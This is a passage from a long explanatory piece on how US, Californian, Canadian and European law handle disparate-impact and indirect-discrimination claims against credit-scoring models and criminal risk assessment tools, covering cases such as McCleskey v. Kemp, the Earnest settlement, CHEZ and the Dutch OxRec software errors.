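On the text alone, the agencies have the better argument. The FTC quotes Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who favors disparate-impact claims under ECOA, as accepting in 2018 that the textual analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them. The question remains open because a court that rejects these claims under ECOA will have to explain why nearly the same words in Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act allow them in a mortgage case.

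Lower-court decisions give limited guidance on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have accepted such claims, with little discussion, and two that have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. The FTC says that no appeals court has accepted them. Several trial courts have done so.

### *Loper Bright* and the two lawsuits

Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. The Justice Department's advice reflects this change. In 2018, its Office of Legal Counsel told the CFPB that reading disparate impact into ECOA was reasonable. In 2026, when asked for the best reading, the office concluded that ECOA does not cover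 disparate impact.

*Loper Bright* weakens both the 1977 effects test and the 2026 rule that replaced it. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's reading. If the judge agrees, she still may not recover damages, because ECOA protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. Lenders would probably argue that this protection covers anything they did while the 2026 rule was in force.

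The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, DC, in May 2026 to overturn the CFPB's rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB did not properly assess the costs or answer the comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The NCLC noted that the suit did not ask for temporary relief, and the rule took effect in July as planned.

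The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NCLC is one of the groups representing them. The Washington case was then still unresolved, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new suit as widening the legal battle.

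If either set of plaintiffs persuades a judge to overturn the rule because the CFPB did not follow the proper procedure, the old wording could return without any ruling on what ECOA means. Even after a win, federal agencies could continue to ignore disparate-impact cases, leaving enforcement to borrowers and states.

### Mortgages and state law

Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself. The Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by one. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the subject to the courts. The comment period ended on 13 February, and the NCLC still described the deletion as a proposal around the middle of the year.

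Deleting the regulation would remove the standard allocation of burdens, though it would not overrule the Supreme Court. Before HUD adopted the regulation in 2013, appeals courts disagreed about whether the claimant had to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed or the defendant had to prove that none did. HUD argues that the regulation is unnecessary because courts no longer owe it deference after *Loper Bright*, but without it lenders and borrowers would lose a common starting point on who must prove what.

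The Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary car loans, credit cards or unsecured student loans. Its protected attributes include disability and having children, but not age, marital status or income from public assistance, all of which ECOA protects. If a neutral mortgage rule excludes many older applicants, they cannot bring an age-based disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, and under ECOA they would first have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute.

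State law fills some of these gaps. According to the NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws allow disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that New York law can allow them, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination. They took effect on 15 December 2025 and are being challenged in a lawsuit. The rules cover lending, housing, employment, contracting and businesses open to the public, and they apply to automated tools as well as to policies that people carry out. A practice with an unequal effect is lawful only if it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and if no less discriminatory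 alternative would achieve that interest.

New Jersey's law also protects more attributes than ECOA does, including disability, sexual orientation and nationality. A lender that uses the same car-loan model nationwide may therefore face a disparate-impact claim in New Jersey that no federal agency would bring. One commenter told the CFPB that banks were unlikely to change their fair-lending programmes much, because states and private claimants could still sue them.

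### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell, who had applied these ideas to a scoring model. She relied on the state's consumer-protection law as well as ECOA. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations or the legal arguments.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, which is the share of the school's former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting to repay them. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

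The school default-rate variable is a good target for a disparate-impact claim because it is a single, identifiable input. Suppose that 40% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants attended schools with high default rates, and that the variable causes one in five of the applicants from those schools to be denied a loan they would otherwise have received. The variable then causes denials for 8% of all Black applicants and 3% of all white applicants. An investigator with access to the model could measure this 5-percentage-point gap by scoring the same applicants with and without the variable.

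Earnest could have answered that a school's default rate helps predict whether its former students will repay, which may be true, especially for recent graduates. But someone who refinances a loan usually has a job and a repayment record of their own, and the school's rate describes other people. The obvious alternative is to rely on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If a model without the school variable predicted default just as well, Earnest would have had trouble defending the variable under any of the tests in the table. If accuracy fell noticeably, the result could have depended on whether the test required the alternative to work equally well.

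The other main allegation concerned a rule applied before the model assessed an applicant's finances. Until 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. ECOA lets lenders consider immigration status, so the attorney general's concern was that the rule risked discriminating by national origin. Causation is simple, as in *Reyes*, because the rule itself causes each refusal and everyone it excludes is a foreign citizen.

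Earnest might have justified the rule by citing the risk that borrowers on temporary visas would leave the country. But it could have dealt with that risk less harshly by offering shorter loans or accepting citizen cosigners.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its staff's inconsistent past decisions, had not tested the models for disparate impact, and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Under the settlement, Earnest must keep written policies for its models, test the models for unfair outcomes, and report to the attorney general.

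A federal agency that follows the CFPB's 2026 rule would not challenge the school variable without evidence that Earnest chose the variable to disadvantage a group. Massachusetts could still challenge it under state law. The immigration rule could be challenged even without a disparate-impact theory, because Earnest used immigration status deliberately and a refused applicant could sue under section 1981.

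## Why unequal effects seldom win a case in sentencing

Suppose a Black defendant can show that a state's risk assessment tool rates Black people high risk twice as often as white people, and that judges follow its ratings. A mortgage applicant with similar evidence could sue under the Fair Housing Act and make the lender justify its model. The defendant usually has no such claim, because no federal statute lets people challenge their sentences for unequal effects alone. He has to rely mainly on the Constitution, which requires him to prove that someone meant to discriminate.

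### *Washington v. Davis*

The purpose requirement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about police recruitment in Washington, DC. Applicants had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test used across the federal government. Black applicants failed four times as often as white applicants, and nobody had shown that higher scorers made better police officers. The court of appeals applied the *Griggs* test and ruled for the rejected applicants. But Title VII did not cover government employers when the case began, so the claim rested on the Constitution.

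The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". The justices worried that the opposite rule could invalidate many taxes, fees and licensing requirements that fall more heavily on poorer people and so on the average Black person. A footnote cited an article that listed bail schedules, which set standard bail amounts for each offence, among the practices at risk. The Court left it to legislatures to extend the *Griggs* approach to new fields.

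Unequal effects can still be evidence of purpose. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), officials refused laundry permits to all of the more than 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to all but one of the white applicants. That pattern had no plausible innocent explanation, but a gap in risk scores usually has several, such as differences in age or recorded convictions.

Proving that officials knew about an unequal effect is not enough either. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court explained that officials must have acted at least partly "because of" the effect, not merely "in spite of" it. An agency that finds a racial gap in its tool's scores but keeps the tool because it predicts well can argue that it acted in spite of the gap.

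### The Baldus study

The best-known attempt to prove discrimination in sentencing with statistics was made in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a U.S. Supreme Court case. A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on research by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth.

Courts had rejected such evidence before. *David Baldus and the Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp* describes Marvin Wolfgang's earlier study of some 3,000 rape convictions in eleven southern states. Black men convicted of raping white women were 18 times as likely to receive a death sentence as men in any other racial combination. In 1968 an appeals court dismissed the study, partly because its data were not specific enough.

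Baldus and his colleagues collected far more detail. They examined over 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s and took account of 230 variables that might explain the sentences without reference to race. The raw figures were these:

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Court imposed death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
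| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants received death sentences. An analyst who checked only for statistical parity by the defendant's race would have concluded that Georgia treated white defendants more harshly. But the rates differed much more by the victim's race, at 11% in white-victim cases and 1% in Black-victim cases. The overall rates are misleading because only about one in seven Black defendants was accused of killing a white person.

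Raw rates do not account for differences between crimes, so the researchers used regression to compare similar cases. In their best-known model, which adjusted for 39 nonracial variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, but only 1.1 times as high when the defendant was Black.

The Court's opinion says that killers of white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence, but the figure is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the chance of a death sentence with a white victim and p₀ the chance in the same case with a Black victim, then

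[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = 4.3.

If p₀ is 10%, p₁ is about 32%, which is 3.2 times as high. This ratio gets closer to 4.3 as death sentences become rarer.

Baldus found the largest racial effects in cases of moderate severity, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In that range, 34.4% of white-victim cases and 14.4% of Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. He testified that McCleskey's case fell in this range.

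The trial judge found the study unreliable. Some of his objections were reasonable, for instance that the researchers often did not know whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain. But he misunderstood the 230-variable model's r² of less than 0.5, concluding that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. r² measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, not how many cases it gets right. Because death sentences were rare, someone who predicted life imprisonment every time would have explained none of the variation and still been right in more than nine cases out of ten.

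### Why McCleskey lost

The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Justice Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Baldus had testified that statistics could not establish what influenced any particular decision.

The Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in employment and jury selection. Powell distinguished those cases because a single employer or jury commission makes the decisions over time, so a pattern can reveal its policy. The Georgia figures combined the decisions of hundreds of different juries, each of which could consider anything relevant about the defendant. An employer can also explain its figures, but jurors may not testify about their reasons, and Powell thought it wrong to make prosecutors defend old decisions. Powell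 also found no evidence that Georgia's legislature had kept the death penalty because of its racial effect.

Powell also argued that the claim had no natural limit, because defendants could use similar studies to challenge prison terms, or disparities by sex or even physical attractiveness. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, which often benefits defendants, he demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

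McCleskey also relied on the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that, under this amendment, an unacceptable risk that race influenced a death sentence should be enough to invalidate it, without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. He calculated from the middle-range figures that 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing white victims would not have received that sentence if their victims had been Black. If the study was valid, he reasoned, race more likely than not determined whether a defendant like McCleskey was sentenced to death. He called the majority's worry about further claims "a fear of too much justice".

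Justice Blackmun, who had written the 1968 opinion rejecting Wolfgang's study, also dissented. He thought the figures, together with Georgia's history and its lack of guidelines for prosecutors, should have shifted the burden of explanation to the state. Justice Stevens suggested that Georgia could keep the death penalty for the most serious murders, where Baldus had found that prosecutors and juries chose it regardless of race.

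Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the cases in the Baldus study through the end of the legal process. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports their finding that killers of white victims were 17 times as likely to be executed. Unlike the 4.3 figure, that comparison does not adjust for differences between the crimes.

Several of Powell's reasons would not apply to a risk assessment tool. A single agency chooses the tool, the tool weighs a fixed list of facts the same way for everyone, and officials can testify about why they adopted it. A pattern in its scores is therefore closer to an employer's hiring record than to the verdicts of hundreds of juries. Proving discriminatory purpose would remain the main obstacle, because an agency can usually say it wanted accurate predictions.

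### Title VI and federal money

For a time, federal civil rights law offered a limited way to challenge unequal effects without proving discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to recipients of federal money, including many state courts, police forces and prisons. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but the Justice Department's regulations also forbade recipients to use methods of administration that had discriminatory effects.

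In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval used such a regulation to challenge Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulation. The Court assumed the regulation was valid, so the federal government could still investigate complaints, negotiate changes or withhold money. The Justice Department relied partly on unequal effects in 2015, when it found that the police and municipal court in Ferguson, Missouri, had violated Title VI.

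In December 2025, the Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately and without a public comment period. A defendant who thinks a state's risk assessment tool has an unjustified racial effect can't sue over that effect under Title VI, and can no longer ask the Department to enforce a rule against it. Even before 2025, a successful complaint would have led to a change in the state's practices or a loss of funding, but not necessarily to a new sentence. Title VI never applied to PATTERN, because the federal government runs its own prisons and is not a recipient of federal aid.

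### California's Racial Justice Act

States may give defendants more protection than the Constitution does. Kentucky and North Carolina passed laws allowing statistical evidence of racial bias in death-penalty cases, though North Carolina repealed its law in 2013. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 goes much further, covering criminal convictions and sentences in general. The California Legislature's *AB 1071* (2025), which amended the Act, repeats the legislature's rejection of *McCleskey*.

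A defendant can prove a violation in any of four ways:

- A judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror in the case showed bias against the defendant because of race, ethnicity or national origin.
- One of these people used racially discriminatory language about the defendant at trial, whether or not on purpose.
- The defendant faced a more serious charge or conviction than similarly situated people of other races who had done similar things, and prosecutors in the county more often sought or obtained such convictions against people of the defendant's race.
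- The defendant received a harsher sentence than similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and courts in the county more often imposed such sentences on people of the defendant's race, or in cases with victims of a particular race.

The last test would cover McCleskey's strongest evidence, which concerned the race of the victim, but the test for charges does not mention the victim's race. Even under the last test, he would still need figures for his own county, which had far fewer cases than Georgia as a whole.

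A defendant need not prove intentional discrimination. To get a hearing, they must present facts that, if true, show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, a standard higher than a mere possibility but lower than "more likely than not". At the hearing, they must prove that a violation is more likely than not. Under the two tests based on patterns, they must show a significant difference that prosecutors cannot explain by race-neutral reasons. Statistical significance helps but is not essential.

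The two pattern tests resemble statistical parity among people with similar cases, so their results depend heavily on which cases count as similar. Accounting for citizenship narrowed the gap between Hispanic and white defendants in federal courts, and comparing people with the same criminal record may likewise narrow a gap between Black and white defendants. Under the Act, however, a court must consider any evidence that biased policing affected those records.

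A similar argument could arise over risk assessment tools, which the Act does not mention. Prosecutors might cite high scores as a race-neutral reason for longer sentences. The Act does not accept reasons influenced by systemic bias, so the defendant could reply that scores based on arrests reflect biased policing.

### How California courts have applied the Act

In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal considered statistical evidence about who faces the death penalty in Riverside County. Prosecutors there sought it against Michael Mosby, a Black man accused of a drive-by murder who had two other murder convictions. One of his experts studied 800 murder cases from 2007 to 2019. Black people made up 20% of murder defendants but 39% of those notified that prosecutors would seek death, while white people made up 25% of defendants and 9% of those notified.

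Based on these raw shares, a Black defendant was about 5.4 times as likely as a white defendant to receive a notice. After adjusting for criminal history, the number of victims and other facts, the expert put the figure at 9.06. For death sentences the figure was 14.09, but that estimate must rest on very few people, because white defendants had received only 4% of those sentences.

The trial judge accepted that the county had a pattern but wanted examples of similar white defendants whom prosecutors had treated more leniently. Mosby then described nine white defendants, including one with a previous murder conviction who had shot a man from his car. Prosecutors gave reasons for each decision, such as mental illness or weak evidence, and the judge refused a hearing.

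The California Court of Appeal ordered a hearing. It held that the statistics and the comparable cases together were enough to require one, and that the prosecutors should present their reasons there. The court left open whether statistics alone could have been enough. In its 2025 findings, the legislature said that statistical evidence should be enough to get a hearing and may be enough to prove a violation. But the Act still requires a comparison with similarly situated people, so a study that ignores criminal records and the facts of the crimes remains a weak basis for a claim.

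Since January 2026 the Act has applied to felony convictions of any age. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1071* (2025) analysis cites an estimate that this could lead to 100,000 claims. Prisoners often need a lawyer and access to prosecutors' data to prove a claim, and the legislature complained that courts had refused to appoint lawyers for them far more often than they had agreed to. In early 2026 the California Court of Appeal (2026) told a trial judge to ask only whether a prisoner's petition stated a plausible claim.

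The clearest successes have involved language. In February 2026 an Alameda County court ordered a new trial for Franklin Lynch after 32 years under a death sentence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *California Racial Justice Act Claim Succeeds*. The district attorney had conceded his claim under the Act.

On 1 June 2026 the California Supreme Court issued its first rulings interpreting the Act, in four death-penalty appeals. It reversed Anthony Bankston's death sentence because the prosecutor had compared him, a Black man, to a Bengal tiger, and noted that both sides agreed on reversal. In *People v. Barrera* (2026), it upheld a death sentence. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that violations of the Act required the court to reverse both the conviction and the sentence (Ettinger, 2026, *Three of five death sentences affirmed as justices clash*). The court upheld Run Chhuon's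 death sentence by four votes to three.

The court refused to overturn old judgments automatically whenever it found a violation. According to the California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026), two justices objected that this and other parts of the rulings narrowed the Act. For judgments before 2021, the Act's exception for harmless violations covers biased conduct and language, but not the two tests based on patterns. After proving a violation, a prisoner with strong county statistics may therefore get a remedy more easily than one who objects to a prosecutor's words.

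The court also limited the Act's ban on death sentences after a violation. It held that prosecutors may seek the death penalty again when they retry the penalty phase, according to *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Reversal in Racial Justice Act Cases* (2026) by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which had filed briefs against parts of the Act.

### *Ewert v. Canada*

The Supreme Court of Canada considered risk assessment tools directly in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results could affect his security level and his chances of parole. He argued that nobody had shown the tools to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

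Ewert won under the Corrections and Conditional Release Act. Section 24(1) requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information about prisoners is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The majority held that this duty covers test results as well as facts such as dates and convictions. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might work less well for Indigenous people but kept using them without researching whether they did, so the court declared that the service had broken the law.

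Ewert's two claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms failed. On his liberty claim, the court found no proof that using the tools was arbitrary or broader than their purpose required. On his equality claim, he did not have to prove discriminatory intent, as McCleskey had failed to do, because Canadian equality law does not require it. But he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment of them.

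Ewert won under the statute because the prison service had a duty to check its tools and had not done so. His equality claim under the Charter failed because he had to show what such a check would have found, and the research did not exist. The declaration he won was a modest remedy, since it did not overturn any decision about him, but it went further than *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court told judges about a missing validation study but let them keep using the tool.

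### What a fairness metric could prove

The same figures would have a different value in each of these disputes.

| Legal basis | What the claimant must show | Most useful statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Protection Clause | Someone acted with a discriminatory purpose | A gap too stark to explain innocently, or proof that officials sought it |
| Racial Justice Act, pattern tests | Harsher treatment than similar people, and a pattern in the county | Rates of serious charges or sentences among people with similar cases |
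| Canada's corrections statute | The prison service did not take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | The lack of a study of calibration for Indigenous prisoners |
| Canadian Charter, equality | The tool has a discriminatory effect | Evidence that the same score means a lower risk for Indigenous prisoners and leads to harsher treatment |

Nguyen and colleagues try to connect fairness criteria to the levels of scrutiny that US courts apply. They place attributes on a scale, with race near the top, sex in the middle and age near the bottom, and propose three cut-off points. Under their proposal, an attribute above the first cut-off should not be an input to the model. If an attribute is above the second, there should be parity between the groups it defines, and if it is above the third, it should not be used to judge whether two individuals are similar.

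The third cut-off comes from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. It requires that two people's outcomes differ no more than the people themselves do. This partly resembles the rule in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), under which defendants who allege racially selective prosecution must show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race, but *Armstrong* also requires proof of discriminatory purpose.

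The framework can help an auditor decide what to examine first, but it doesn't predict who would win in court. Courts choose a level of scrutiny according to how a government classifies people, and a tool that ignores race does not classify anyone by race, so a large racial gap in its scores does not by itself trigger strict scrutiny. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Davis* as support for group fairness because the Court said that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant". The Court meant that impact can help to prove discriminatory purpose, not that the Constitution requires equal rates. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has validated the order of their three cut-offs.

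Some statutes require group statistics. California, for example, requires reports on its pretrial risk assessment tools that show risk levels and predictive accuracy by race and gender, along with any unequal effect by income. These reports give defendants and lawmakers evidence that McCleskey and Ewert had to look for on their own, but a reporting requirement does not limit how large the gaps may be.

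In research papers, a sentencing tool's "disparate impact" usually means that some rate differs between groups. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use "disparate racial impact" for a lack of parity. In US sentencing law, the phrase usually describes a statistic, not a cause of action (a legal ground for suing). A defendant who cited such a paper in federal court would still need evidence of why officials chose the tool or how they meant to use it.

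## Direct and indirect discrimination in European law

The European Union's equality directives, which member states must write into national law, forbid both direct and indirect discrimination and do not require proof of intent. In a US court, by contrast, someone who challenges a risk assessment tool usually has to prove that an official meant to discriminate.

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A bank that refuses applicants because they are Roma discriminates directly. If it refuses everyone from certain streets where many Roma people live, it may be discriminating indirectly and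 will have to justify the rule.

### Motive, justification and proof

Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, but a good motive does not excuse it. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of pensionable age swim for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Peter James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. Although the council only wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because James would not have had to pay if he had been a woman.

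Direct discrimination is also hard to justify. EU law allows specific exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires a certain attribute, and lets employers justify some differences in treatment based on age. It has no general exception for accurate prediction, so a lender could not defend using ethnic origin in a score by showing that it predicts default. The lender could, however, cite accuracy to defend a neutral variable, such as length of employment, that disadvantaged an ethnic group.

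Indirect discrimination is the EU counterpart of disparate impact, but the burden of proof differs. In most US claims, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the EU, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that the rule is necessary, which includes showing that milder means would not work. The claimant does not always need statistics, because the directives also cover a rule that "would put" a group at a disadvantage.

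The EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover sentencing, but the European Convention on Human Rights can. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered psychological tests that decided which children went to special schools. In Ostrava, 50.3% of Roma pupils attended such schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The court found indirect discrimination without proof of intent, which the US Supreme Court had required in *Washington v. Davis*.

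### *CHEZ* and the electricity meters

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) that a neutral criterion can amount to direct discrimination. In most of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, electricity meters were about 1.7 metres above the ground. In Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district, the electricity company put them six to seven metres up on pylons, saying that residents had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there, complained that she could not read her meter to check her bills.

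The company treated everyone in the district alike, and Nikolova was not Roma. The Court held that she could still bring a claim, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents.

The Court left that finding to the Bulgarian judges but pointed to facts suggesting that the company was acting on a stereotype. The company had said in other cases that it was mainly Roma people who tampered with meters. It offered no proof of the damage, which it claimed was common knowledge. It had also kept every meter in the district out of reach for years, including those of customers who had never tampered with theirs.

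If ethnic origin had played no part in the decision, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Preventing theft and accidents is a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court would have to ask whether other measures could achieve it and whether the stigma and inconvenience to residents were excessive.

*CHEZ* applies easily to a lender that marks down a district because its managers believe that Roma people do not repay. Its application is less clear when an algorithm selects the district from repayment data and nobody has thought about ethnicity. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers are too quick to treat such cases as indirect discrimination. In their view, a model may discriminate directly if it relies on a variable inseparable from a protected attribute, as pensionable age was from sex in *James*. Few financial variables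 are linked to ethnicity that closely, so most proxies in credit models probably still fall under indirect discrimination.

### The Finnish credit-scoring decision

In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which decided it in March 2018.

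The lender's scoring system used sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The lender acknowledged that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

That acknowledgement is unusually good evidence that the system failed the test for blindness described earlier. No one needed a causal model to establish this, because the system added points for being female.

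Svea Ekonomi argued that statistical scoring helped it meet its legal duty to assess whether borrowers could repay. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that the lender had to look at the applicant's own circumstances, such as his income and debts, and not at how often other people of his sex or language had defaulted. It found direct discrimination on several grounds at once, prohibited the practice, and set a €100,000 fine that the lender would have to pay if it continued.

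The decision protected a man from Finland's large Finnish-speaking majority, so a claimant does not have to come from a disadvantaged group. A US court would have reached the same result on sex. But ECOA does not list language or residence as protected attributes, and it allows some scoring by age.

### Software errors in OxRec

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. From 2018 it used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which researchers at the University of Oxford had developed from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. OxRec uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, drug use, income and a score for their neighbourhood, to estimate the chance that they will reoffend within one or two years. A person is classed as high risk if their chance of committing any offence within two years is at least 50%, and as low risk if it is below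 30%. Probation staff used the tool more than 43,500 times a year.

In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published a highly critical report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). Some of its criticism concerned plain mistakes in the probation service's software, which had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and so rated prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high. The software also gave drug problems too little weight in predicting general reoffending and treated everyone as having no severe mental illness.

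To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate ran correct and faulty versions of OxRec on every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For general reoffending, the faulty version gave a risk category that was too low for 14.4% of combinations and too high for 6.7%, a total of about 21%. For violent reoffending, the total was about 6%.

The Inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), stated that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. The simulation does not show this, because it gives rare and common combinations of answers equal weight. The share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%. That figure also covers all the defects together, not just the swapped formulas.

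It is also not known how many sentences the errors changed. Probation staff's final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but they might often have reached the same view without it. However, the service encouraged them to trust the tool, telling them in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

### Neighbourhood and income in OxRec

The swapped formulas and the incorrect drug weight were unrelated to ethnicity, and OxRec could discriminate even without errors. Oxford's original version included migration background. The Dutch service left it out because using it would have treated people differently by ethnicity, contrary to Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one.

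OxRec kept the neighbourhood score and income. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister responsible said that the score selected people by socioeconomic status. Both replies address direct discrimination, but Van Dijck was concerned that a neutral variable could have an unequal effect.

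The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, a public body may use such variables only if they substantially improve the tool's quality, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The body must also monitor the tool continuously.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concludes that the probation service had not met these conditions and that its use of the variables was therefore prohibited. The service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the variables. It defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimated chance of reoffending by only 0–2% on average, but such a small effect makes it hard to argue that the score is necessary. A small change can also still matter near a threshold, where a rise from 29% to 31% moves someone from low to medium risk.

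The Inspectorate based its finding about OxRec on the lack of a justification for using two likely proxies. It did not measure whether OxRec gave people with a migration background higher scores or overestimated their risk. This is a reasonable way to apply a rule that puts the burden of proof on the user, but it does not show how much harm the variables did.

The Inspectorate also recommended retraining OxRec regularly, and said that removing a variable properly requires re-estimating all the weights. Re-estimation should make the tool more accurate, but it could make the proxy problem worse. Oxford's researchers estimated the weights for neighbourhood and income in a model that also included migration background. If developers fit a new model without migration background, those two variables may absorb part of its effect, much as the district did with race in the earlier lending example.

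### The argument in the Dutch parliament

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The justice ministry's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), states that the service had already corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, and that nobody could establish afterwards whether the errors had led to different advice, let alone different sentences. Dutch News reported in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) that the service's director, Jessica Westerik, said she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

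Some politicians worried more about removing the variables than about using them. In the written exchange *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), the MP Coenradie asked whether it was responsible to delete proven risk factors out of fear of "alleged discrimination". State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically associated with reoffending, and that ignoring them could make risk estimates less realistic. He said the service would remove a variable only if it led to an unjustified distinction between people.

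Coenradie's argument has some merit, because a less accurate tool can lead to more crime or to needless detention. But an association with reoffending shows only that a variable may be useful. Under the European test, the service also has to show that the variable adds something the other inputs do not, and that the gain is worth the harm. Without a comparison of the tool's accuracy with and without the two variables, neither side can say how much accuracy the Netherlands would lose by deleting them.

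The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the service has fixed its faults. Until then, staff rely on their own structured judgement and on checks by colleagues. In February the government's Algorithm Register listed *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* as "in development" and noted that researchers were repeating the Dutch validation study. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but no update appears to have come out by early December.

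### Can a formula detect indirect discrimination?

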